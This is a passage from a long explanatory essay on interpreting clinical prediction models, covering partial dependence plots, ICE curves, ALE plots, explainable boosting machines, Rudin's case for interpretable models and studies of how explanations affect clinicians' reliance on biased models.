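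All the models were about equally accurate on the full data, with AUCs of 0.80, but their plots differed in places, and differed more with less data. In the smallest samples, of about 10,000 people and roughly 100 events each, the shape of a curve depended more on the type of model and on which people were in the sample. The simpler models also predicted better in these samples. An interaction that appears in one flexible model fitted to a few thousand patients may therefore be due more to the choice of model than to a real pattern in the patients.

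It is hard to find a study that plots age against heart rate and shows that a regression misses their interaction in the same patients. Hilton and colleagues found that their logistic regression was generally less accurate than their boosted trees, but this comparison of overall performance doesn't show whether the regression missed that interaction. Mathematically, a two-way plot can reveal what a regression misses, but this still needs to be demonstrated for age and heart rate in real patients.

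### Checking the interaction on new patients

A hospital can test an interaction in its own model without an explainer by recording what happens to new young and old patients, with and without a high heart rate. Suppose it follows 200 patients in each of these four groups and the number who deteriorate matches the model's predictions, rising from 4 to 8 with a high heart rate among the young and from 12 to 40 among the old. A high heart rate is then associated with 14 more deteriorations per 100 old patients and 2 more per 100 young ones. The difference of 12 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

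The same patients would not be enough to show an interaction in log-odds, where the estimate is 0.65, plus or minus about 1.4. The hospital would need more than 900 patients of each kind for that range to exclude zero. An analyst who tests for an interaction only by adding a term to a logistic regression could therefore dismiss one that is clear in percentage points. It is better to choose the scale before looking at the results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever scale gives the preferred answer.

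Suppose that only 20 of the 200 old patients with a high heart rate deteriorate, while the other three groups turn out as predicted. The observed interaction is then 2 points, with a margin of about 6, so there is no good evidence of an interaction in these patients. The curves in the two-way PDP would still spread apart, because the model predicts twice the real risk for the old patients with a high heart rate. If a high score brings extra nursing, they would get more than they need, but if it leads doctors to rule out an operation, the error could seriously harm them.

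## When does a partial dependence plot hide an interaction or a bias?

A partial dependence plot (PDP) for one input can be flat even when the input matters a lot, because the input may raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others. The plot can also be misleading when inputs are correlated, or when the hospital has seen few patients of a certain kind. Some readers also think they see interactions in curves that can't show them.

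### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a second hospital has a model that makes these predictions, and the four kinds of patient are again equally common:

| | Normal heart rate | High heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 8% | 4% |
| Old | 10% | 14% |

A high heart rate lowers the predicted risk from 8% to 4% for young patients and raises it from 10% to 14% for old ones. The PDP for heart rate averages the two groups, which gives 9% at both normal and high heart rates. The curve is therefore flat, and a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores heart rate.

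Goldstein and colleagues got the same result from simulated data. They generated 1,000 records in which one input had a slope of −5 or +5, depending on whether another input was below zero, and fitted gradient boosted trees. The PDP for the first input was nearly flat, although a scatter plot of that input against the outcome showed an obvious relationship. Plotting the raw data is therefore an easy way to check a flat curve.

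A bias by sex can disappear in the same way. Suppose women and men really deteriorate equally often, at 6% with a normal heart rate and 16% with a high one, but the model has learned this:

| | Normal heart rate | High heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 12% |
| Men | 6% | 16% |

The PDP for sex shows 11% for both women and men. If the hospital gives extra nursing to everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more, men with a high heart rate get it, but women with the same heart rate and the same real risk do not. Comparing average scores would also miss this, because both averages are 11%. Counting who gets the nursing, as in section 3, would reveal it, because half the men qualify and none of the women do.

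### Splitting the average

ICE curves, which show one patient each, reveal the cancellation. In the first table, the young patients' curves fall and the old patients' curves rise. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, found a real example in a dataset of 270 heart patients. They trained a random forest on 80% of the patients and drew ICE curves of resting blood pressure for the rest. As blood pressure increased from 100, the predicted risk of heart disease fell for some patients and rose for others. Above 130, it rose for most patients.

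Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, describe how the decision tree mentioned in section 4 finds what separates the two groups. For heart rate, it works like this:

1. Shift each patient's curve so that it averages zero, which leaves only its shape.
2. Try every way of splitting the patients in two by another input, such as age under 65 or not.
3. For each split, measure how far the curves in each group are from their group's average.
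4. Keep the split with the smallest total distance, then repeat within each group until further splits help little.

The distance for a group $G$ is

$$R(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{k}\bigl[c_i(h_k)-\bar c_G(h_k)\bigr]^2$$

where $c_i$ is the shifted curve of patient $i$, $\bar c_G$ is the group's average curve, and the $h_k$ are the heart rates on the plot.

In the cancelling example, a young patient's shifted curve goes from +2 to −2, an old patient's goes from −2 to +2, and the average is zero at both ends. Each patient contributes 2² + 2² = 8, so 100 patients give a total of 800. Splitting by age reduces the total to zero, because every curve then matches its group's average. Splitting by an irrelevant feature, such as the day of admission, would leave it at about 800. The tree therefore splits by age, and the analyst gets two regional effect plots, one falling by 4 points and the other rising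 by 4.

REPID handles one input at a time, so it may divide the patients differently for heart rate and for blood pressure. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced a more general version, GADGET, in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. GADGET finds one set of groups for several inputs together. They tried it on a model of the Florida defendants' risk scores for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 Black and White defendants. The ordinary PDPs showed only a slightly higher average risk for Black defendants than for White ones, and for women than for men.

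GADGET split the defendants at about age 32 and then by their number of prior crimes. The differences by race and sex were small among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many. They were larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias there. They also point out that they explained their own model of the scores, so the result doesn't establish how the commercial tool works.

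These methods are probably the best remedy for averaging, but they have limits. If race is not among the model's inputs, the tree can only split on a proxy such as district, and the auditor has to notice that district is related to race. GADGET can use SHAP values in place of ICE curves, but then it easily misses effects that involve three or more inputs unless it recalculates the values after each split. In a simulation with such effects and a boosted-tree model, it made the necessary second round of splits in only 10% of runs without recalculation, compared with about 90% with recalculation or with ICE curves.

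### Patients who do not exist

Wright and colleagues' heart data include the highest heart rate each patient reached in an exercise test, which tends to be lower in older people. At age 70, the PDP for age averages the model's predictions over all the patients' heart rates, including rates that hardly any 70-year-old could reach. Real records can't show whether the predictions for these unrealistic combinations are accurate (see section 1).

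Molnar's claim in the chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* that a PDP "cannot be trusted" when inputs are correlated is too strong as a general rule. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which the effect of one input depended on another, and varied the correlation between the two. They trained a neural network 30 times at each level and checked whether GADGET split on the right input. With ICE curves and PDPs, GADGET always did so at correlations up to 0.7, but at 0.9 its first split was on the wrong input in 30% of runs. This problem could not be detected from the network's accuracy, since its average error was no higher at 0.9 than at the lower correlations.

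Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) showed in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that developers can also manipulate PDPs to hide discrimination.

### Accumulated local effects

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot avoids most unrealistic queries by changing each patient's record only slightly. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, set out the calculation. For heart rate, it goes as follows:

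1. Divide the range of heart rates into intervals.
2. Take the patients whose real heart rate lies in an interval, and run the model on each of them twice, with heart rate at the bottom and at the top of that interval.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero.

As a formula,

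$$\hat f_{\text{ALE}}(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(h)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\bigl[f(z_k,x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}})-f(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}})\bigr]-C$$

where interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ patients, $k(h)$ is the interval that contains $h$, and $C$ is the constant that centres the curve.

Suppose half a hospital's patients are young, with heart rates between 60 and 100, and half are old, with heart rates between 80 and 120. The model gives sensible answers for both groups but a wild one for young patients above 100, whom it has never seen:

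| Change in heart rate | Points added for young patients | Points added for old patients | Rise in the PDP | Rise in the ALE plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 1 | 1 (no such patients) | 1 | 1 |
| 80 to 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 to 120 | 20 (no such patients) | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The PDP rises by 16 points, 10 of which come from young patients who do not exist. The ALE plot rises by 9 points because it uses only old patients for the last step.

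ALE needs patients in every interval. According to the documentation for Accelerated Data Science's *Accumulated Local Effects*, it also needs more data than a PDP, spread nearly evenly. Narrow intervals can leave too few patients in each, but widening them brings back the unrealistic queries. ALE also requires an input whose values have an order. Race has no natural order, so the software has to impose one, for example by placing groups with similar other inputs next to each other. The shape of the plot then depends partly on the order chosen.

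Different parts of an ALE curve can also be based on different patients. Suppose every 20 beats adds 1 point for young patients and 5 for old ones, at all heart rates. The PDP is a straight line that rises by 3 points every 20 beats. If the lowest 20-beat interval contains only young patients, the middle one equal numbers of young and old, and the highest only old patients, the ALE curve rises by 1, then 3, then 5. It bends upwards because the share of old patients grows with heart rate, although no individual patient's curve bends. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work that considers PDPs conceptually sounder than ALE for interpretation, and this example shows why someone might prefer them.

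ALE does not solve the problem of averaging either. If half the patients at every heart rate are old, the ALE plot for the cancelling model is as flat as the PDP. Herbinger and colleagues give a real example with hourly bicycle rentals. On working days, rentals peaked at rush hour and dipped around midday, and on other days the pattern was reversed. The overall ALE curve did not show this difference, but a single GADGET split revealed it.

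The two plots often look alike in practice. Wright and colleagues drew both for age in the heart data and found only small differences, despite strong correlations. They suggest that the correlated inputs may have had similar effects without interacting much, or that the model may not have captured the correlation properly. Both plots are easy to draw, and a large difference between them is a reason to check which predictions are for patients unlike any in the data.

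### Few patients and wide margins

A PDP can be unreliable even when the records behind it are realistic, if there are too few of them. In Wright and colleagues' PDP, the predicted risk of heart disease fell between the ages of 30 and 43, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. The dataset has few patients under 40 or over 70, so the ends of the curve are unreliable. The young patients in the study also had more heart disease than young people in general, probably because of how the study selected them.

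Density marks help a reader spot regions with few patients. The simplest are small ticks along the axis, one for each patient. Goldstein and colleagues instead mark the deciles, so that a tenth of the records lies between neighbouring ticks, and put a dot on each ICE curve at the patient's real value. The parts of a curve far from its dot are the most speculative.

On a two-way plot, ticks along the axes don't show which combinations of values are rare. A hospital may have many old patients and many patients with a high heart rate, but hardly any old patients with a high heart rate. Both axes would then be full of ticks while one corner of the plot was almost empty. It is better to draw each patient as a dot. If that corner contains ten patients, two of whom deteriorated, the observed risk is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

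To put a confidence band around a partial dependence curve, the analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of the patients, with repeats allowed, and redraws the curve each time. The band covers the middle 95% of these curves. If the analyst uses the same model throughout, the band shows only how much the average depends on which patients were in the sample. Refitting the model each time also shows how much its predictions depend on the training data, which usually matters more to a hospital. Even then, the band can be too narrow where there are no patients. Decision trees extend their last prediction unchanged into empty regions, so the refitted models may agree there even though no data support their predictions.

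The shaded areas on GADGET's plots instead show how much patients' individual curves differ, so adding more patients would not necessarily narrow the shading.

The H-statistic, which section 4 showed can be large for a trivial interaction, is especially misleading when effects cancel. In the cancelling model, the interaction is smaller than in the running example (2 percentage points in each cell instead of 3), but H is larger (0.55 instead of 0.42) because heart rate has no average effect to add to the total. If neither input had an average effect, H would be 1 however small the interaction was. Checking the interaction in percentage points as well avoids this problem.

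In simulated data, Herbinger and colleagues found that H was above zero even for an input that had no influence on the outcome. They instead propose shuffling the outcomes among the records, which destroys every real relationship, and refitting the model many times. They count an input as interacting only if its ICE curves vary more in the real model than in nearly all the refitted ones. In the same simulation, this test never counted the irrelevant input as interacting. It can still fail if inputs are so strongly correlated that the model learns a false interaction more easily than the true one.

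### Bends and tilted lines

A bend in a one-way PDP shows that the average effect isn't a straight line, but it doesn't show an interaction. A model could add 2 points at age 40, 6 at 60 and 4 at 80 for every patient, whatever their heart rate. Its PDP for age would rise and then fall without any interaction. The cancelling model has a straight PDP despite a strong interaction.

Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026), in *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, mistakenly treat a bend in a PDP as evidence that the effect of one input depends on others. In their PDP for age, the predicted risk rises, peaks and then falls slightly. They write that bends and kinks "usually mean 'it depends'". On that basis, they list an interaction between age and maximum heart rate, in which older patients with a low maximum have a higher risk.

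That combination would have the highest risk even without an interaction. If old age adds 5 points and a low maximum heart rate adds 4, patients with both get 9, more than anyone else. If the two interacted, these patients would get more or less than 9. A two-way plot of age and maximum heart rate could have shown whether they interact, but Nahar and colleagues plotted four other pairs. Their SHAP plots suggest that another input, the slope of part of the heart tracing during exercise, changes the effects of both. The interaction they claim may exist, but the bends are not evidence for it.

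They also misread one of the two-way plots. The lines of equal risk for that slope and chest pain during exercise run diagonally, which they take to mean that the two make each other worse. Diagonal lines show only that both inputs affect the prediction. The lines would also be diagonal, and evenly spaced, if risk were the sum of two straight-line effects. To see an interaction, the reader has to check whether the effect of one input changes with the value of the other, as in section 4.

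Some of the bends may also reflect individual patients the model has memorised, since it classified 99.9% of the training records correctly. Its 93.7% accuracy on test records may also be too high. Nahar and colleagues say they removed 272 duplicates from 1,190 records, but that accuracy matches 223 correct answers out of 238, and 238 is exactly a fifth of the original 1,190. The duplicates therefore appear to have stayed in, and some test records may be copies of training records.

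### When an interaction is a bias

Suppose a careful analysis confirms that a model adds 14 points for a high heart rate in old patients and only 2 in young ones, as in section 1. The PDP would look the same under each of three possible explanations. Old patients with a racing heart may really be in more danger. The data may be sparse, with the 20% prediction for these patients resting on a handful of cases. Or staff may have responded more slowly when old patients' heart rates rose, so that more of them deteriorated than should have.

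Calibration helps separate them. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% deteriorate. The follow-up in section 4, with 200 new patients of each of the four kinds, tests this. If 40 of the 200 older patients with a high heart rate deteriorate, as predicted, a gap in the data is an unlikely explanation. If only 20 do, the analyst should check how many such patients the training data contained and whether the predicted 20% changes much when the model is refitted.

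The hospital should also compare error rates, but a difference between age groups does not prove that the model is wrong. Suppose every predicted risk in the table is correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and the hospital flags patients with a risk of 10% or more. It then flags all the old patients with a high heart rate and nobody else. It catches 40 of the 52 old patients who deteriorate (77%) but none of the 12 young patients who do. It also raises false alarms for 46% of the old patients who stay well and for none of the young ones. The hospital might reasonably decide that missing every young patient is unacceptable and lower the threshold, but retraining the model would not be the obvious solution.

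A calibration check can also miss errors that cancel out. In the example with women and men, the average predicted risk for women is 11%, and 11% of women deteriorate. Comparing averages by sex would not reveal that the model overestimates risk by 4 percentage points for women with a normal heart rate and underestimates it by 4 points for women with a high heart rate. To detect these errors, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes at each heart rate within each sex.

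Unfair treatment is the hardest explanation to detect, because it can change the outcomes. If slow responses caused some of the 40 deteriorations, the model is well calibrated and its prediction accurately reflects how the hospital treats old patients. If the recorded outcome is instead transfer to intensive care, and doctors transfer old patients less readily, the bias runs the other way, and the model will give these patients lower scores than their illness warrants. It will still pass a calibration check against recorded transfers, much as the care-management algorithm predicted costs accurately. To detect such bias, the hospital would have to check the scores against an outcome that depends less on doctors' decisions, such as cardiac arrest, and compare how quickly staff responded to young and old patients with the same vital signs.

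## Would a model that can be read directly avoid the problem?

A glass-box model is simple enough in form that people can read or plot exactly how it works. Replacing a complex model with one would avoid some of the problems described so far. An auditor would not have to send it unrealistic queries, and a developer could not give the explainer one set of answers and the patients another, as long as the hospital runs the model the auditor read. But a glass-box model can still learn a bias from its training data, and it may predict less accurately than a complex one.

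### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for glass-box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. It can also match the model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

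Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is fair for the rule lists in section 3, which are meant to reproduce a model's decisions, but too strong for a partial dependence plot. The 12% average for patients with a high heart rate in section 1 is correct, but it leaves out the difference between young and old patients. Rudin also suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which fits them better.

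She also argues that when the data are a table of meaningful inputs, black boxes are often no more accurate than models that can be read directly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. On the Florida data, a list of three rules predicted arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A reader can see at once, without SHAP, that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. People may disagree about whether that difference is acceptable.

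Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which together are called a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture, and researchers can check it for a particular dataset by trying to find such a model, though this can take a lot of computation and expert time.

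She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce because regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal accuracy.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

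Three rules are too few for most hospital problems. A generalized additive model is more flexible, because it gives each input a curve of any shape and adds the curves up. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, extended it with terms for selected pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted risk, and $g$ converts it to log-odds. The constant $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a surface for the pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, which the analyst can plot as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

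The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a common version of this model, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in *InterpretML*, a free software package. Its original training procedure works like this:

1. Start with every curve flat.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, letting it split only on the first input, such as age. Add a small fraction of its output to the age curve.
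3. Do the same for heart rate and every other input in turn, then return to age. Repeat this for thousands of rounds.
4. Look for pairs in the errors that are left. For each pair, cut each input once, which sorts the patients into four groups, and average the error in each group. Try all the cuts and keep the best.
5. Rank the pairs by how much error this removes, and fit surfaces for those at the top of the list.

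In ordinary gradient boosted trees, each tree can use several inputs. In an EBM, all the trees for age combine into a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the software looks up the patient's value in each table, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The plots show those tables, so a reader could use them to reproduce the prediction by hand.

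In the running example, the single-input curves alone would give the same risks as the logistic regression in section 4. The remaining errors are 0.6 points in each cell, with opposite signs in neighbouring cells. One cut on age and one on heart rate separate them exactly. In a larger model, this pair would be ranked against all the others by squared error summed over all patients, so an interaction that affects only a handful of people can easily be left out.

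### Age and heart rate as a pair term

An EBM that matched the four-cell table exactly would have a baseline of −2.80 in log-odds. The age curve would contribute −0.73 for young patients and +0.73 for old ones, and the heart-rate curve −0.52 for a normal rate and +0.52 for a high one. The heat map for the pair would contain these numbers:

| | Normal heart rate | High heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young | +0.16 | −0.16 |
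| Old | −0.16 | +0.16 |

For an old patient with a high heart rate, the sum is

$$-2.80+0.73+0.52+0.16=-1.39$$

which is a risk of 20%.

The heat map is exact but easy to misread. A young patient with a normal heart rate gets +0.16, although that patient has the lowest risk. This value only corrects the two curves, which alone would give a risk of 1.7% instead of 2%. To see the effect of a high heart rate at each age, the reader has to add the heat map value to the curve, which gives +0.71 for young patients and +1.37 for old ones.

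*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a type of model that saves the reader this addition. A locally additive model can have several curves for one input, each for a different group of patients. Here it would have one heart-rate curve for young patients, rising by 0.71, and another for old patients, rising by 1.37. The method first trains a complex model and splits the patients into groups where their ICE curves differ, much as REPID does. It then fits the locally additive model to the real outcomes and discards the complex one.

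The paper tested both kinds of plot on 25 people, about half of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. Although the plots contain the complete answer, participants got only 54% of questions right with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. Everyone saw the two kinds in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected them.

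A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk of dying. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent them home without that care.

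The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

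An expert can edit such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall, but zero may not be the right value. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die, while otherwise similar patients with asthma die 5% of the time with intensive care and would die 20% of the time without it. The model learns a term of −0.85 for asthma. Setting it to zero raises the predicted risk only to 11%. Deciding whom to admit requires the 20% risk without intensive care, which corresponds to a term of about +0.70. If nearly all the asthma patients went to intensive care, the records can't supply that number, so it has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

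Counting decisions and outcomes, as in section 3, would probably not have revealed this problem. Patients with asthma died less often in the records, so a model that gave them low scores would have looked accurate and well calibrated. To find the problem, a doctor had to read the rule and recognize that it was absurd.

The model may not have had to be readable to reveal the asthma pattern. Switching asthma on and off in every record would have exposed the same pattern in a neural network, and an analyst could have repeated the test for all 46 inputs. Finding every harmful combination of inputs this way would have been much harder, whereas the additive model had only ten pair terms to check. One showed that among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer, risk rose with age.

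The plots also exposed a quirk in how heart rate was recorded. The curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently the records used zero for every rate in the normal range. The age curve jumped at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may have treated the very old differently, though the jump may also be an artefact. The plot can't show which explanation is right, but the hospital can use it to decide what to investigate.

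### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Caruana and colleagues compared several models on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting readmission within 30 days, for which they trained on 195,901 patients. The figures are AUCs, as in section 4:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
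| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs lost essentially nothing, and most of its advantage over logistic regression came from the curves.

Plain logistic regression fits only straight-line effects and no interactions, so studies that use it as the readable model can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. *Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared this kind of regression with random forests on 243 datasets. The forest was more accurate on 69% of them, and its average AUC was 0.867, against 0.826 for the regression. The gap was about the same on the 67 datasets from medicine and the biosciences, and it tended to grow with the number of inputs.

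Published clinical comparisons look better for regression. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, which found no advantage for machine learning on tabular clinical data. They conclude that no method is best everywhere. They suggest that results vary partly because of the amount of data, since a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per candidate input as a regression. But Couronné and colleagues found no significant link between dataset size and the gap in accuracy, so the amount of data can't fully explain the variation. The 2019 analysis compared only AUCs, and 56 of its 71 studies did not report calibration.

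The 2026 paper on locally additive models tested them on 24 public datasets from many fields. On the ten datasets with categories to predict, they matched or beat XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on six and did worse on four. On the 14 with a quantity to predict, they did worse than XGBoost on 11. They were never worse than an EBM without pairs, but an EBM with pairs beat them on 11 of the 24. Most hospital risk models predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the locally additive models fell behind XGBoost less often when predicting categories.

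Small medical datasets often can't show which model is most accurate. *Predicting Heart Disease* (Schlegel, 2026), a course project, trained a logistic regression, a neural network and an additive model on 734 patients, and all three were about equally accurate. The additive model was still useful because its cholesterol curve spiked at zero, which meant a missing value. Most of the patients with missing values had heart disease. The regression's single coefficient for cholesterol could not have shown this.

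### Objections

Readable models learn proxies too. The district model in section 2 is about as readable as a model can be, and it still gives Black patients lower scores. Rudin argues only that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. That seems right when one input is an obvious proxy. When several inputs together form a proxy, each curve may look harmless, so the auditor still has to compare scores and errors between groups.

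Correlated inputs make a model harder to edit safely. In the example from section 2, the group attribute *a* and the clinic code *b* are always equal. An EBM trained in small steps on each input in turn will end up close to 5*a* + 5*b*. If an expert deletes the term for *a*, the gap between the groups falls from 10 points to 5. If the expert instead removes *a* from the data and retrains, the model becomes 10*b* and the full gap returns. It is safer to edit correlated inputs together and then measure the gap again.

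The training software's default settings can also affect the curves. Since February 2024 the software has by default smoothed the curves and no longer taken the inputs strictly in turn, and InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation warns that this may change the curves. Correlation between inputs can also produce false pairs. If heart rate interacts with age, and older patients take more medicines, the ranking may pick heart rate and medicines instead. Lou and colleagues expect such a term to shrink once the true pair enters the model and the software refits the model. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) nevertheless lists false pairs among the weaknesses of EBMs and proposes a different way of selecting inputs.

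Pair terms also leave out any pattern that needs three inputs, such as a fast heart rate that is dangerous only in old patients who take heart drugs. In the 2026 paper's simulated data, the effect of one input depended on two others. An EBM with pairs explained 71% of the variation, and a locally additive model explained 99%. Analysts can add three-way terms to an EBM by hand, though these are hard to plot. In the readmission data, the model with pairs was within 0.001 of boosting, so larger interactions can't have mattered much for the patients as a whole, though they might still matter for a small group.

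In *Interpretable Prediction of Myocardial Infarction Using Explainable Boosting Machines*, Kucukakcali, Balikci Cicek and Akbulut (2025) left out even the pairs to keep the plots simple. Their model identified heart attacks with an AUC of 0.980, mainly from troponin, the blood test that doctors already use for the diagnosis. Age and heart rate were both inputs, but the model could not have learned an interaction between them in log-odds. In the cancelling example in section 5, such a model would predict 6% for every young patient and 12% for every old one. Its flat heart-rate curve would describe the model perfectly, but the model would predict 12% instead of 14% for old patients with a high heart rate.

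A model can also have a readable form and be too big to read. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and looking at them all would take 74 hours at a minute per plot. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk, which helps with one patient but could leave a bias in a minor term unnoticed. *No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models need explanations too. Rudin agrees that no single definition will work and wants each field to set its own. Until a field does so, her proposed ban would be hard to apply there.

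*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a more basic objection, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's ban would allow an opaque model where no readable model performs as well. But higher accuracy on past records does not guarantee better outcomes. The pneumonia networks were the most accurate models available, and they could have led doctors to send patients with asthma home.

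Images and text are the hardest cases for models that can be read directly, since a curve for each pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. For text, a hospital can turn notes into a table of meaningful inputs, as Caruana and colleagues did with summaries of doctors' notes. The program that converts the notes may be a black box, however. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, the network might match the bird's head and feathers to those of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

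The viewer can see which parts the network matched, but not why it scored them as similar, because an ordinary deep network still does the scoring. The matches could still expose a crude error. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that had picked up the word "portable", which showed what kind of machine had taken the image. If that word appeared as a typical sign of pneumonia, a radiologist would notice, although Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would also have revealed it.

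## Do explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

Most faults in a model are harder to spot than reliance on the word "portable" on an X-ray. In the best-known experiment with a deliberately biased model, the explanations pointed to the fault, but clinicians still made many more mistakes than they did without the model. Those explanations were heatmaps on X-rays, so the result may not hold for LIME or SHAP charts. Most other experiments used models that were sometimes wrong but not biased against anyone. In several of them, explanations made people follow the model more often, whether or not it was right.

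### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the model will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the model changes a person's decisions. Accuracy, which is how often the resulting decisions are right, is separate from both. A doctor can distrust a model and still follow it, for instance at the end of a long shift.

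Trust is warranted if it matches how well the model performs for the kind of patient being treated. Overreliance means following the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring the advice when it is right.

Accuracy can rise while overreliance gets worse. Suppose a doctor and a model make yes-or-no diagnoses and disagree about 30 patients. The model is right about 20, and the doctor is right about the other 10. If the doctor accepts the model's answer half the time, regardless of who is right, the final diagnosis is correct for 15 of the 30. Suppose seeing an explanation leads the doctor to accept the model's answer 70% of the time, again regardless of who is right. The final diagnosis is then correct for 17. But the doctor now accepts a wrong answer for 7 patients instead of 5, and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

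If the model were right about only 10 of the 30, the same persuasion would lower the number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 13. An experiment with an accurate model therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice a bad one. Researchers can test that only by including wrong advice and reporting the results for it separately.

### X-ray heatmaps and a model that overdiagnosed pneumonia

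Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

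There were nine vignettes, in an order that The Hospitalist describes:

1. Two came without any model, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy.
2. Six came with a model's ratings for the three diseases. The ratings came from a standard model in three vignettes and from a deliberately biased one in the other three.
3. One came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

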